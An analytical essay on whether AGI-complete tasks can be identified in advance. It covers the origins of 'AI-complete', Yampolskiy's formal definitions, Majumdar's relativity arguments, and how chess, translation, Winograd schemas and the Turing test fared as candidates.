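# Whether AGI-complete tasks can be identified in advance, and what follows for forecasts of AGI

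## What would make a task AGI-complete?

A task is AGI-complete if any AI system that mastered it would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning it could do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Researchers have proposed candidates since the 1980s, including language understanding and human-level vision. The idea matters to anyone with a timeline (a probability distribution over the date AGI arrives), because a forecaster who could identify an AGI-complete task in advance would know what to watch for.

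In practice, forecasters usually face this question after an AI system has done something that experts once said would take general intelligence. That success alone doesn't show whether AGI is here, whether it is near, or whether the task needed less than the experts supposed and AGI is no closer than before.

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a written debate, much of it about this problem, between Abram, who thinks AGI may well be a few years off, and Tsvi, who does not. Tsvi argues that people who watched language models improve rightly concluded that the models were surprisingly general, but should also have concluded that fluent conversation takes less general intelligence than everyone had assumed. Abram half agrees, having expected such fluency to come with much more understanding than it did. But Abram also thinks the abilities may belong together and merely be arriving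 one at a time, as early aeroplanes flew before they flew well. Which interpretation is right matters a lot for forecasts. By Tsvi's account, Abram gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030, while Tsvi gives the AI companies' current line of work less than 4%.

### Where the term came from

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the older term "AI-complete" in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", which describes a class of computing problems where a fast method for any one would yield a fast method for all. In a 1987 doctoral thesis on daydreaming, Erik Mueller called it another AI-complete problem, arguing that anyone who solved one such problem could solve the others.

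The term "AI-complete" entered the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, in 1991. *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, Yampolskiy's 2012 attempt to formalize the idea, reprints the entry. It applies the label to problems whose solution "presupposes" a solution to building a human-level intelligence, and describes such problems as "just too hard". Its examples are human-level vision and natural language. According to the entry, these look like separate modules, but every attempt so far had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require. The 2003 version of the entry, *AI-complete*, has almost the same wording, with the year updated.

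Stuart Shapiro brought the term into more scholarly use in a 1992 encyclopedia article. Yampolskiy quotes his reasoning on several areas, including language and vision. Shapiro argues that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would also be a complete intelligent system. He argues similarly that correctly interpreting images implies general intelligence, if "interpreting" is taken broadly enough. The vision argument depends heavily on that condition. Any task will need general intelligence if it is defined to include everything a person might do with the result, but the need for generality then comes from the broadened definition.

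The terms "AGI-complete" and "AGI-hard" followed as the abbreviation "AGI" spread in the 2000s. *A Theoretical Framework to Formalize AGI-Hard Problems* (Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz, 2010) proposed formal definitions based on the informal talk of AI-complete and AI-hard problems. By late 2022, people building AI products used "AGI-hard" routinely. The essay *What is AGI-hard* recommends using the term to end arguments, by treating any product that requires solving an AGI-hard problem as science fiction until somebody has a plan for AGI. Most people who use "AGI-complete" today mean roughly what Montalvo's contemporaries meant by "AI-complete".

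### Three claims under one name

What they meant was never quite one thing. Alex_Altair and Costanza R, in *AI-Complete*, a reference entry on an AI safety forum, call a problem AI-complete if solving it is "equivalent to creating Artificial General Intelligence". Equivalence could be a fact about the finished system, or about what its builders had to know. They add that people mostly use the term to convey how hard a problem is, which is a third matter. It helps to pull apart three claims:

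- The capability claim: any system that does the task can also do everything else people do.
- The construction claim: nobody could build a system that does the task without first knowing how to build AGI.
- The evidence claim: success at the task is strong evidence that the system is an AGI.

Shapiro's remark about language is a capability claim, while the Jargon File's "presupposes" is closer to a construction claim. Either claim can be true without the other.

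Suppose a company trains a network to translate, finds that it translates perfectly, and then unexpectedly discovers that it can do everything else too. If every perfect translator turned out this way, the capability claim would hold for translation, but the construction claim would still be false because the company did not know how to build AGI when it started.

*What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, a set of working notes on what would follow if some standard AI problem were solved, describes the opposite case, using the example of a system that makes first-rate translations of difficult mathematics books. Even if we assume the system understands the mathematics deeply, it might not be able to answer a question about it, prove a theorem or propose a new definition, because nothing connects its understanding to any output except translated prose. The capability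 claim fails for this system even if building it took every idea that AGI would take. The notes conclude that no narrowly scoped problem can be AI-complete. That seems right about the capability claim, or at least anyone who disagrees has to show how the system's understanding could be used for anything besides translation, but it doesn't affect the construction claim.

A commenter called devi drew a related distinction in reply to KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Devi separated problems that programmers will probably not solve before they create superintelligence from problems whose solutions they could fairly easily reuse to build a human-level AI. Devi expected perfect machine translation to be in the first group but doubted that it was in the second. Devi also explained well how people come to call problems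 AI-complete. They see that a problem is very hard and that nobody knows how to solve it, see that the same is true of AI in general, and infer that the two problems are the same. To justify that inference, they would also need to argue that solving one would make the other easy.

The evidence claim is much weaker than the capability and construction claims, and it can be true when both of them are false. Suppose an examiner sets a long written exam across every university subject and gives it to 100 AI systems, of which 10 are AGIs. All 10 AGIs pass, and so does one of the other 90, because its builders got hold of the answers and stored them in a table. A system picked at random from all 100 has a 10% chance of being an AGI, while one picked at random from those that passed has a 10 in 11 chance, or about 91%. Passing is therefore strong evidence that a system is an AGI. Yet the capability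 claim is false, because the lookup table passed and can do nothing else, and the construction claim is false, because its builders needed only a copy of the answers.

The example also shows why the evidence claim can become false over time. The 91% figure applies only to those 100 systems. Suppose builders hear about the exam and start training their systems for it because they want the prestige of a pass, and 30 of the 90 systems that aren't AGI now pass. Only 10 of the 40 systems that pass are then AGI, so the probability that a passing system is AGI falls to 25%, even though the exam hasn't changed. Anyone who relies on a task as evidence has to keep checking who has been preparing for it and how.

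### Sufficient and necessary tasks

A task is sufficient if mastering it implies AGI, which restates the capability claim. A task is necessary if failing at it rules out AGI. Reading a page of plain prose and answering questions about it is a fair example of a necessary task. No system that fails at this would ordinarily count as an AGI, though one that succeeds may be able to do little else.

Forecasters want sufficient tasks, because a system's success at one would show that AGI had arrived. They usually have only necessary tasks, because these are easier to identify. If AGI means doing everything people can do, then anything people can do is necessary by definition. (If it means doing most of what people can do, no single task is strictly necessary, though failure at a basic one still counts against a system.) To show that a task is sufficient, someone has to rule out every possible system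 that does the task but lacks the other abilities AGI requires, including systems built by methods nobody has invented yet, since a single such system would disprove the claim.

One easy way to construct a task sufficient for AGI is to combine all the necessary ones. But the combined task is just the definition of AGI written out at length, so observing a system master it would be no easier, and would happen no earlier, than observing AGI itself.

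People who comment on benchmarks (fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems) are often careful not to treat a high score as evidence of general intelligence just because a low score is evidence against it. ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of problems meant to be new to the system attempting them. OpenAI's o3 model scored no higher than 3% on it, though later models have scored far higher. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* took the result as clear evidence that the leading models fell far short of human-level general intelligence. It added that a human-level score would not be evidence that a model had reached that level of general intelligence, and that the test's designers never meant it to be.

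Passing a test that is necessary for AGI is some evidence that a system is an AGI. If failing the test lowers the probability of AGI, passing must raise it, or the forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose a forecaster gives a new system a 10% chance of being an AGI and a 50% chance of passing, and treats the test as strictly necessary, so that failing would lower the chance of AGI to 0%. Passing must then raise it to 20%, because the average over the two equally likely outcomes has to be 10%. This is much weaker evidence than passing a sufficient test would provide, and the more likely the system was to pass, the weaker it is.

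### In advance and afterwards

Identifying an AGI-complete task in advance means naming it before any system has mastered it, which requires reasoning about systems that do not exist. Recognising the task's significance afterwards means judging what the mastery showed, when the successful system is available to examine. The examiner in the example above can then settle the matter in a minute by asking the lookup table a question that was not on the exam.

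Some people are content to recognize AGI only after it arrives. In *agi (disambiguation)*, a friend who is asked what AGI is answers, "We'll know AGI when we see it", and compares this to the court case about obscenity. That may be true, but it doesn't help with forecasting, because a forecast has to describe the event in advance so that others can later check whether it was right. Recognition afterwards is also not always as quick as it was with the lookup table. Abram and Tsvi are looking at the same language models and still disagree about what the models' fluency demonstrates.

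People tend to judge in advance whether a task is AGI-complete by how difficult it feels. *What is AGI-hard* notes in a footnote that AI could already turn a short comment into code in 2022, but that turning a work request from a project tracker into code felt AGI-hard. It then asks "but why?" and leaves the question open. The same essay reasons that if modelling another person's mind is AGI-hard, then a language tutor that adapts to its pupil is not a viable product. A founder who accepts that premise would drop the project, and would have no good reason to if the premise was only a feeling.

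A candidate task named in advance also needs a stated scope and standard. Otherwise, when a system does some version of the task, those who called it AGI-complete and those who disagreed can both claim to have been right. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes how early AI researchers answered claims of the form "No machine could ever do X!" by building programs that did X in a "microworld", a small and tidy domain. SHRDLU, a 1970s program, followed instructions and answered questions in English about a simulated arm and some geometric blocks, and it more or less understood English within that domain.

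When a system masters a candidate task and experts respond that the task never required general intelligence, outsiders tend to suspect them of cheating. The computer scientist Larry Tesler joked that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes "a constantly moving goalpost", with the criteria shifting each time an AI masters something that people thought needed human intellect. The suspicion is sometimes fair, but withdrawing a candidate can also be an honest correction. If the new system fails at things that any person with the same skill could do, then mastering the task was not sufficient for general intelligence, even if people had believed it was.

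### Sufficient for which AGI?

Current definitions of AGI differ in what they measure, so a task that would be sufficient under one may be irrelevant under another. The discussion so far has not accounted for these differences.

Many definitions of AGI require a wide range of abilities. Bostrom's asks for common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across many domains. *A Definition of AGI* scores this range as a percentage, giving GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both models do well in fields that depend on knowledge but have severe gaps elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. Under a definition like this, a single task could be sufficient to show that a system is AGI only if it drew on every ability being measured. Even a very hard exam would not qualify if a system could pass it without remembering anything from the day before.

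Other definitions compare the system with a person, so they depend on which person and how much time that person gets. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* proposes a sliding scale on which a system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each. A one-second AGI has to beat them at recognising objects or spotting an ungrammatical sentence. A one-minute AGI also has to answer questions about a short text or video and justify an opinion. Under this definition, a candidate task needs a specified duration, because a system that performs perfectly on one-second tasks may still be unable to complete work that takes an afternoon.

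The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficient acquisition of skill at tasks one was not prepared for. On that view, no fixed skill can be sufficient for AGI, because a system might have acquired it through enormous preparation. An AGI-complete task would have to involve learning something new, with the amount of practice taken into account. Economic definitions are instead based on whether AI can do the work people are paid for, or how much it changes the economy, so how the system acquired its skills matters little.

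Suppose a system has learned every office job from millions of hours of recorded work, but needs a thousand games to learn a card game that most children learn in three. It would count as AGI under an economic definition limited to office work, but not under Chollet's definition. Under Chollet's definition, then, even all those jobs together are not a sufficient task.

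## Can AGI-completeness be proved?

Montalvo borrowed the word "complete" from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. In that field, completeness is a precise property, and mathematicians have proved that many problems have it. If someone could prove the same of an AI task, forecasters would no longer have to rely on how hard the task feels.

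### How completeness works in mathematics

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. NP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding a solution might take far longer. Sudoku on grids of any size is in NP, because a computer can check a completed grid in polynomial time. Nobody has proved whether every problem in NP is also in P.

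A reduction is a procedure that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that a solution to the new instance yields a solution to the old one. Suppose you want to colour a map in three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. You can write your requirements as a logical formula: France is red, green or blue; France and Spain are not both red; and so on. Any way of making the whole formula true gives you a way to colour the map.

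A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for everything in NP. The halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop, is NP-hard, but it isn't in NP because no algorithm can solve it.

A proof that a problem is NP-complete must cover every problem in NP, including those nobody has thought of yet. This is possible because each one has, by definition, a fast program for checking solutions. In 1971 Stephen Cook showed how to describe any such program's workings in a logical formula that can be made true exactly when a solution exists. In 1972 Richard Karp published a list of 21 NP-complete problems, many of them about things like routes and schedules that seem to have little to do with logic.

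Some classes have no complete problem. One example is the class of all problems that a computer can solve within 2ⁿ steps, within 2 to the power 2ⁿ, or within any taller tower of powers, as long as the tower's height is fixed for each problem. A taller tower provably always lets a computer solve more problems, so for any problem in the class, some other problem in the class is too hard to reduce to it. The set of things people can do might also have no complete task, or none except the whole set bundled together.

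### Yampolskiy's construction

Applying these ideas to AI first requires a definition of the class of AI problems. Yampolskiy reviews two attempts. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who were working on puzzles to keep automated programs off websites, called an AI problem hard if no current program could solve it and AI researchers agreed it was hard. That definition relies on expert opinion about difficulty, so it can't show that solving one problem would solve the rest. Demasi and colleagues defined an AGI-hard problem as one at least as hard as any problem that requires human-level intelligence. Their definition is usable only if we already know which problems require that level of intelligence.

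Yampolskiy's own definition is based on what people can do. It uses a human oracle, an imaginary function in a computer program that takes a string of text and returns the answer human minds would give. One version, HumanBest, can do anything any human mind can do. Another, HumanAverage, returns the average answer of all human minds. The definition allows a computer to help people read the input, for example by playing a video file, but not to help them solve the problem. Otherwise the oracle would have a computer's abilities as well as people's.

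The definitions then closely follow those for NP:

- An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve.
- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and every AI problem reduces to it in polynomial time.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it, whether or not people can solve it.
- A problem is AI-easy if a computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

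*Turing Test as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (Yampolskiy, 2013) adds a category called C-complete for the problem of artificially reproducing a mind's internal states, which concerns consciousness rather than ability.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In his proof, the test is an AI problem because the human oracle, by definition, performs as people do. Every other AI problem reduces to it because each has an input string and an output string, so the judge can type the input as a question and expect the output as the answer.

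For example, the reduction could be applied to the problem of deciding, from a photograph of a mole and the patient's age, whether a doctor should remove the mole. Suppose the photograph has 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with three numbers giving the colour of each. A short program writes out all 3 million numbers as text and adds, "These numbers describe a photograph of a mole on a 52-year-old's back. Should a doctor remove it?" It sends this message to the machine taking the Turing test. (A human taking the test would see the picture, because the rules allow a computer to convert formats.) If the machine replies "Yes", the program returns "yes" as the solution. The program's work grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so it runs in polynomial time. If the machine always gave the answer HumanBest would give, it could therefore solve the dermatology problem, and the same procedure would work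 for any other problem that people can solve.

A machine that only had to match HumanAverage would not need to know any dermatology. Most people who saw the mole would say they weren't sure and suggest seeing a doctor, so the machine could match them by saying the same. The reduction produces expert answers only if passing the test requires the best answer any human could give. Such a test is far harder than the usual Turing test, which a machine can pass by seeming like an ordinary person.

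Once Yampolskiy has established that the Turing test is AI-complete, he can show that other problems are too by reducing the Turing test to them. One is question answering, if questions can refer back to earlier ones. Yampolskiy thought that machines like Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, could already handle stand-alone questions. Speech understanding is another, because software can turn any written question into a spoken one.

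Programming is AI-hard in this scheme, because one can turn any message from the judge into the assignment "write a program that replies to this as an average human would". But programming isn't AI-complete, because some assignments may be beyond any human. Chess isn't AI-complete either, because a starting position can't hold enough information to encode other problems. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so a position can hold at most about 237 bits, less than 30 characters of ordinary text.

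*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) develops a model of computation that includes a human, and uses it to classify problems by how much work the human and the machine each have to do. The label "AI-complete" alone doesn't describe how much of a problem machines can already do. The paper's model can represent people who are slow, who are right only some of the time, or who do better when they are paid.

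Šekrst's *AI-Completeness* (2020) gives examples of the resulting pairs of human and machine workloads. In recognising printed or handwritten text, the human's work probably stays constant however long the document is, while the machine's grows polynomially. In a Turing test, both grow in proportion to the number of sentences, as long as the human remembers the conversation. If the machine instead has to resend everything said so far at every step, it sends 55 sentences in a ten-sentence conversation and 5,050 in a hundred-sentence one. The human's work grows just as fast if we count the time spent rereading.

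This is a better way to track progress, because the human's share of a task can shrink gradually. But a machine that no longer needs help with one problem may need just as much help as before with another, unless one reduces to the other.

Šekrst also doubts that a machine that solved an AI-complete problem would necessarily have human-like intelligence. The doubt comes from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument that a computer could converse in Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding the language. Philosophers still disagree about this argument, but it concerns whether a machine understands, not how many things it can do, so it doesn't affect forecasts of AGI as defined by ability. Šekrst's more important point for forecasting is that people get by with good but imperfect solutions to very hard problems, so it is odd to demand perfect ones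 from AI. Yampolskiy's proof, however, applies only to perfect solutions.

### Why the proof doesn't extend to real tests

Yampolskiy's proof works if the Turing test requires HumanBest's answers, but only because the judge may ask anything, so every AI problem is already one of the possible questions. In this respect, the test resembles the task in the previous section that combined everything people can do.

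NP has a similarly unsurprising complete problem, which is to decide whether a given checking program would accept any solution for a given input within a given time limit. NP-completeness became useful because Cook and Karp showed that much more specific problems were complete too. To do the same for AI, someone would have to show that a narrow task such as driving contains every other human ability. Question answering and speech understanding do not count as narrow tasks, because they are as open-ended as the Turing test.

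Yampolskiy's reason for excluding chess also applies to every benchmark. A benchmark of 1,000 fixed questions contains only 1,000 problem instances, and perfect answers to them can't be turned into an answer to a different question.

A live conversation with a length limit is finite too. If it is limited to 5,000 characters, each a letter or a space, there are about 10⁷¹⁵⁷ possible conversations, so in principle a machine could pass by looking up suitable replies in a table. Nobody could build the table, because the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Some philosophers and computer scientists conclude that any program small enough to exist could pass only if it had concepts and could reason. They may well be right, but proving it would mean showing that every small program without those abilities fails. Mathematicians are a long way from proving anything of the kind, and they haven't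 even proved that P and NP are different.

Real systems also make mistakes, and a nearly perfect system may be useless for a reduction, because a reduction can turn all the instances of one problem into a tiny fraction of the instances of another. If one in every 10,000 questions in a very long Turing test is about dermatology, a machine can get all of those wrong and still score 99.99%. Similarly, the reduction from the Turing test to programming uses only assignments to write programs that reply as a person would. A system could fail all of these assignments and still write all the software that businesses want.

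A finite test can still provide statistical evidence. Suppose an examiner draws 300 questions at random from a large pool and a system answers all of them correctly. A system that failed on 1% of the pool would have only about a 5% chance of doing this (0.99^300), so the examiner can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. But the remaining failures could all involve the same missing ability, and the result applies only to that pool.

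### Predicting and compressing text

Language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, a task almost as open-ended as the Turing test. You can ask a model about a mole by writing a document that describes the mole and ends "The dermatologist replied:", then letting the model continue it. Predicting text as well as possible would require very broad understanding. A model would have to solve the mystery to predict the murderer's name in a detective story, and multiply to complete "7,919 times 6,101 equals".

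Compressing text amounts to the same task as predicting it. If a predictor gives the actual next word a probability of p, a compression program can store that word in about log₂(1/p) bits, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files. Since 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter has offered a prize for compressing a fixed extract from Wikipedia, because he thinks doing it well takes intelligence. The size of the decompression program counts towards the total, so entrants can't cheat by storing the text inside it.

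Ideal text prediction cannot be AI-complete in Yampolskiy's sense, because people can't do it, but it might be AI-hard. The argument that it requires wide understanding applies to an ideal predictor, and nobody has identified a finite score that requires the same understanding. This is difficult partly because text is never fully predictable, so even an ideal predictor would need some bits for each word. Nobody knows exactly how many, which makes it hard to tell how far a real system is from the ideal.

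More seriously, a missing ability may barely affect the average. Suppose one word in 10,000 depends on several steps of careful reasoning, and a system that can't reason needs 10 extra bits for each of those words. Its average rises by only 0.001 bits per word. If its average is 3 bits per word, that is an increase of about 0.03%, and a small improvement in predicting punctuation could make up for it. A forecaster therefore can't choose a score in advance and be sure that any system reaching it will be able to reason.

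### General compared with what?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that a system can be an AGI only relative to a set of tasks, a probability distribution over those tasks (how often each one appears), a way of scoring performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. One of the framework's nine requirements for AGI is breadth, which means succeeding on at least a stated share of tasks drawn from the distribution.

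Majumdar's first theorem is that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks but not under another. The proof uses a system that does one task well and another badly. The system can meet the requirements if the distribution contains only the first task, but it fails if the distribution contains only the second. These distributions are extreme, but realistic ones could give the same result. For example, a system might succeed on 97% of the tasks in office work but only 60% of those in nursing.

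Majumdar also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can stop a system from being an AGI. The theorem doesn't quite establish this. Suppose a system must succeed on at least 95% of tasks and currently succeeds on all of them. Adding tasks it can't do would disqualify it only if they made up more than 5% of the total. Tiny changes can disqualify only a system that is already close to the limit. If it fails on 4.9% of tasks, replacing slightly more than 0.1% of the tasks with ones it can't do would be enough.

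Another of Majumdar's theorems is that no finite set of observations can settle whether a system is an AGI for every possible distribution. That is true of borderline systems. But the proof compares a distribution on which the system meets the breadth requirement with one that includes too many tasks it can't do, and the two distributions can be easy to tell apart. With a 5% limit on failures, for example, the system might never fail under the first distribution and fail 6% of the time under the second. The chance of no failures in 300 tasks would then be 100% under the first and about one in 100 million under the second.

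Majumdar also argues that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI, even if the system is examining itself. By Rice's theorem, on which the argument relies, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have it or none do. The theorem is about programs that might run forever, so it is doubtful that it applies to systems with fixed resource budgets. If there are 1,000 tasks and each has a one-hour limit, an examiner can run the system on all of them and have the results within 1,000 hours. Even if Majumdar is right, an examiner could still reach the right answer about a particular system, because the result rules out only a procedure that works for every system.

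By Majumdar's own reasoning, an AGI timeline is meaningful if it specifies the tasks, how to weight and score them, and the resources the system may use. The lesson for forecasters is therefore more modest than Majumdar's conclusion that AGI timelines are "category errors".

Treating people as the standard of general intelligence may not avoid these choices. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people aren't general either. Goldfeder and colleagues think evolution made humans good at what they needed to survive, and humans then defined generality by what they are good at. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, regarded by many as the greatest chess player ever, who is far better at chess than other people but much worse than programs that are not especially hard to write. Humans also can't navigate by echolocation,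 as some animals do. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people seem general to themselves only because they don't notice what they can't do.

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis and the entrepreneur Elon Musk objected that this argument wrongly equates general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. They argued that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Their reply seems right, because Hassabis and Musk describe an idealized brain with unlimited resources, and by that standard a very simple computer would be general too.

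Still, a forecaster doesn't need people to be general. If the question is when AI will be able to do the cognitive tasks that people do, human abilities are a suitable yardstick, even if they are a small part of all possible abilities. Someone who wants to know when AI could run a hospital has no reason to care that neither the doctors nor the AI can echolocate. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate the objection that they are only arguing about words, and reply that a misleading definition could lead the whole field to pursue too narrow a goal. That is a reason for researchers to aim beyond human abilities, but it doesn't make a forecast about matching them less meaningful.

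Forecasters who measure AI against humans must still say which humans they mean. Two forecasters could agree on how fast AI is improving and still give very different dates for AGI if one means HumanBest, a standard no individual comes close to meeting, and the other means a competent office worker.

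## What happened to the tasks once thought to need general intelligence?

Since nobody has proved that any specific test is AGI-complete, a forecaster might look at how past candidates turned out. The best known are chess, translation, a reading test called the Winograd Schema Challenge, the Turing test and research mathematics. AI systems have now succeeded at all of them, at least by the standards most people had in mind. Hardly anyone thinks the winning chess computer was an AGI, but it is harder to say whether the systems that now prove theorems are.

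### What the experts claimed

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, noted that people generally believe chess takes thinking. He argued that a machine that played well would therefore force us either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to narrow our idea of what thinking is. Newell, Shaw and Simon went further in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), writing that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor".

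The boldest claim came from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes the passage, in which Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. He wrote that programs able to do it would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game because they would rather discuss poetry. This is a capability claim, about what else the finished program could do, whereas Newell and colleagues made something closer to a construction claim, about what its builders would have had to discover.

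The argument that translation needs general intelligence began with *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, in which Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that machines would never translate well. He gave the example of a short story in which a boy finds his toy box and "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" means a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out. When colleagues suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge, he replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, and that even this would not be enough because people infer endless further facts from the ones they know. For example, someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five. Bar-Hillel (1962) added that the quality of fully automatic translation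 would never approach that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

Bar-Hillel argued that translation needs knowledge of the world, but he did not say that a machine with that knowledge would be generally intelligent. Others did say that a machine that understood language as a whole would be. Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that anyone who built an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would probably either have already built one that could do everything else people can do or be very close to building one.

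Hector Levesque's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2011) proposed a test based on sentences much like Bar-Hillel's. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to, and changing one word changes the answer. If a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, "it" is the trophy, but if "it" is too small, "it" is the suitcase. Levesque considered making the evidence claim that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably thinking in the full sense in which people think, but settled for the weaker evidence claim that it was very probably behaving in a way that would show thinking in a person.

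Alan Turing proposed the Turing test as a very general measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen (2025) explain in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that the machine would have to imitate people in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour" that a conversation can cover. Yampolskiy later made the test the defining example of an AI-complete problem.

The most famous claim about what research mathematics requires, though less famous than Hofstadter's about chess, is probably the physicist Roger Penrose's. He argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that mathematicians recognise truths through conscious insight that no computer program could reproduce. Simon and Newell had been much more optimistic, predicting in the late 1950s that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would prove an important new theorem.

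| Task | What mastered it | What that system lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Every other skill, including answering questions about chess |
| Translation | Specialised neural networks for much everyday text by the late 2010s, then general language models for sentences like Bar-Hillel's | The specialised networks could only translate |
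| Winograd schemas | Language models with extra training on similar questions, 2019 | The ability to hold a conversation or write a sensible page |
| Five-minute Turing test | GPT-4.5, instructed to play a certain kind of person, 2025 | The ability to keep learning from experience as people do |
| Research mathematics | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026 | Equal skill at work whose results are hard to check |

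### Chess and search

Deep Blue relied mainly on searching through possible moves. A program of this kind lists its legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on. At a set depth, it scores each position by features such as the pieces left and the safety of the king. It then works backwards, assuming each player will pick their best move, and plays the move that guarantees it the best score.

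Looking ahead in chess takes a lot of computing. *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011) gives an average of 38 legal moves per turn, so looking six turns ahead, three for each player, means examining 38⁶ positions, or about 3 billion. *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001) reports that Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second and Kasparov about two. Deep Blue would therefore take 15 seconds to examine 3 billion positions. Chess programs reduce the work by no longer examining a move once they find a reply that makes it worse than an alternative. At best, this lets them look about twice as far ahead for a similar amount of work.

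None of this gave Deep Blue any other ability. Davis, writing after Kasparov won their first match in 1996, pointed out that the program couldn't explain what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Davis thought Hofstadter had still been right about something deeper, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding the program's weaknesses and exploiting them. Deep Blue couldn't do that, and an improved version won the next year's match without learning to.

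Hofstadter quickly conceded that a program could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter in 1996, in a story The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. Simon admitted he had expected chess computers to succeed by considering only selected moves, as people do, rather than by brute force.

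Work on chess also didn't lead researchers to the core of human intellect, as they had hoped it would. Ensmenger concludes that computer chess produced few fundamental insights, and that the brute-force methods that won tournaments distracted researchers from more general ones. So both the capability claim and the construction claim were false for chess.

### Winograd schemas and hidden cues

The wording of a test question can also reveal its answer. In one Winograd schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner says, "Now I have to get it removed." The test-taker must say what "it" refers to. In the other version, the owner says "repaired" instead of "removed".

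Suppose a program has no information about storms, trees or houses except counts of how often words appear near each other in a large collection of text. "Repaired" appears near "roof" 9,000 times and near "tree" 300 times, while "removed" appears near "tree" 8,000 times and near "roof" 2,000 times. The program chooses the more common pairing, so it answers "roof" for "repaired" and "tree" for "removed" and gets both versions right. If the story is changed so that the wind blows the roof off a shed and into a tree, and the owner wants to get it removed from the branches, the program still answers "tree", even though "it" now refers to the roof.

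Levesque tried to exclude questions that a program could answer by counting how often words appear together, but some are easy to miss. Trichelair and colleagues (2019), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, judged that 37 of the 273 questions in the standard collection had such a giveaway association. That is too few to explain the later high scores, because a program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would average about 155 correct answers, or 57%.

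Other cues are too subtle for people to notice. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to write roughly 44,000 questions similar to Levesque's. They then removed questions whose answers simple classifiers could predict from a language model's representation of the text. The best model scored 79.1% on the filtered test, compared with 94% for people. Yet a model trained on WinoGrande scored 90.1% on the original 273 questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that researchers were probably overestimating machines' common sense.

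The difference between 79.1% and 90.1% is only a rough measure of the effect of cues. Filtering out questions that are easy to answer from a language model's representations may also remove some that a model can answer for good reasons, so the filtered test is partly harder by design. Still, people found it only slightly harder than the original.

The successful models had also practised. The model that scored 90.1% had first trained on about 40,000 WinoGrande questions, whereas most adults can answer a Winograd schema the first time they see one. In a 2016 contest, before anyone had such a training set, the best program got only 58% of the questions right. Like the builders who trained their systems for the university exam, researchers were preparing for an announced test, which makes success weaker evidence. (The ARC-AGI tests try to prevent such preparation.)

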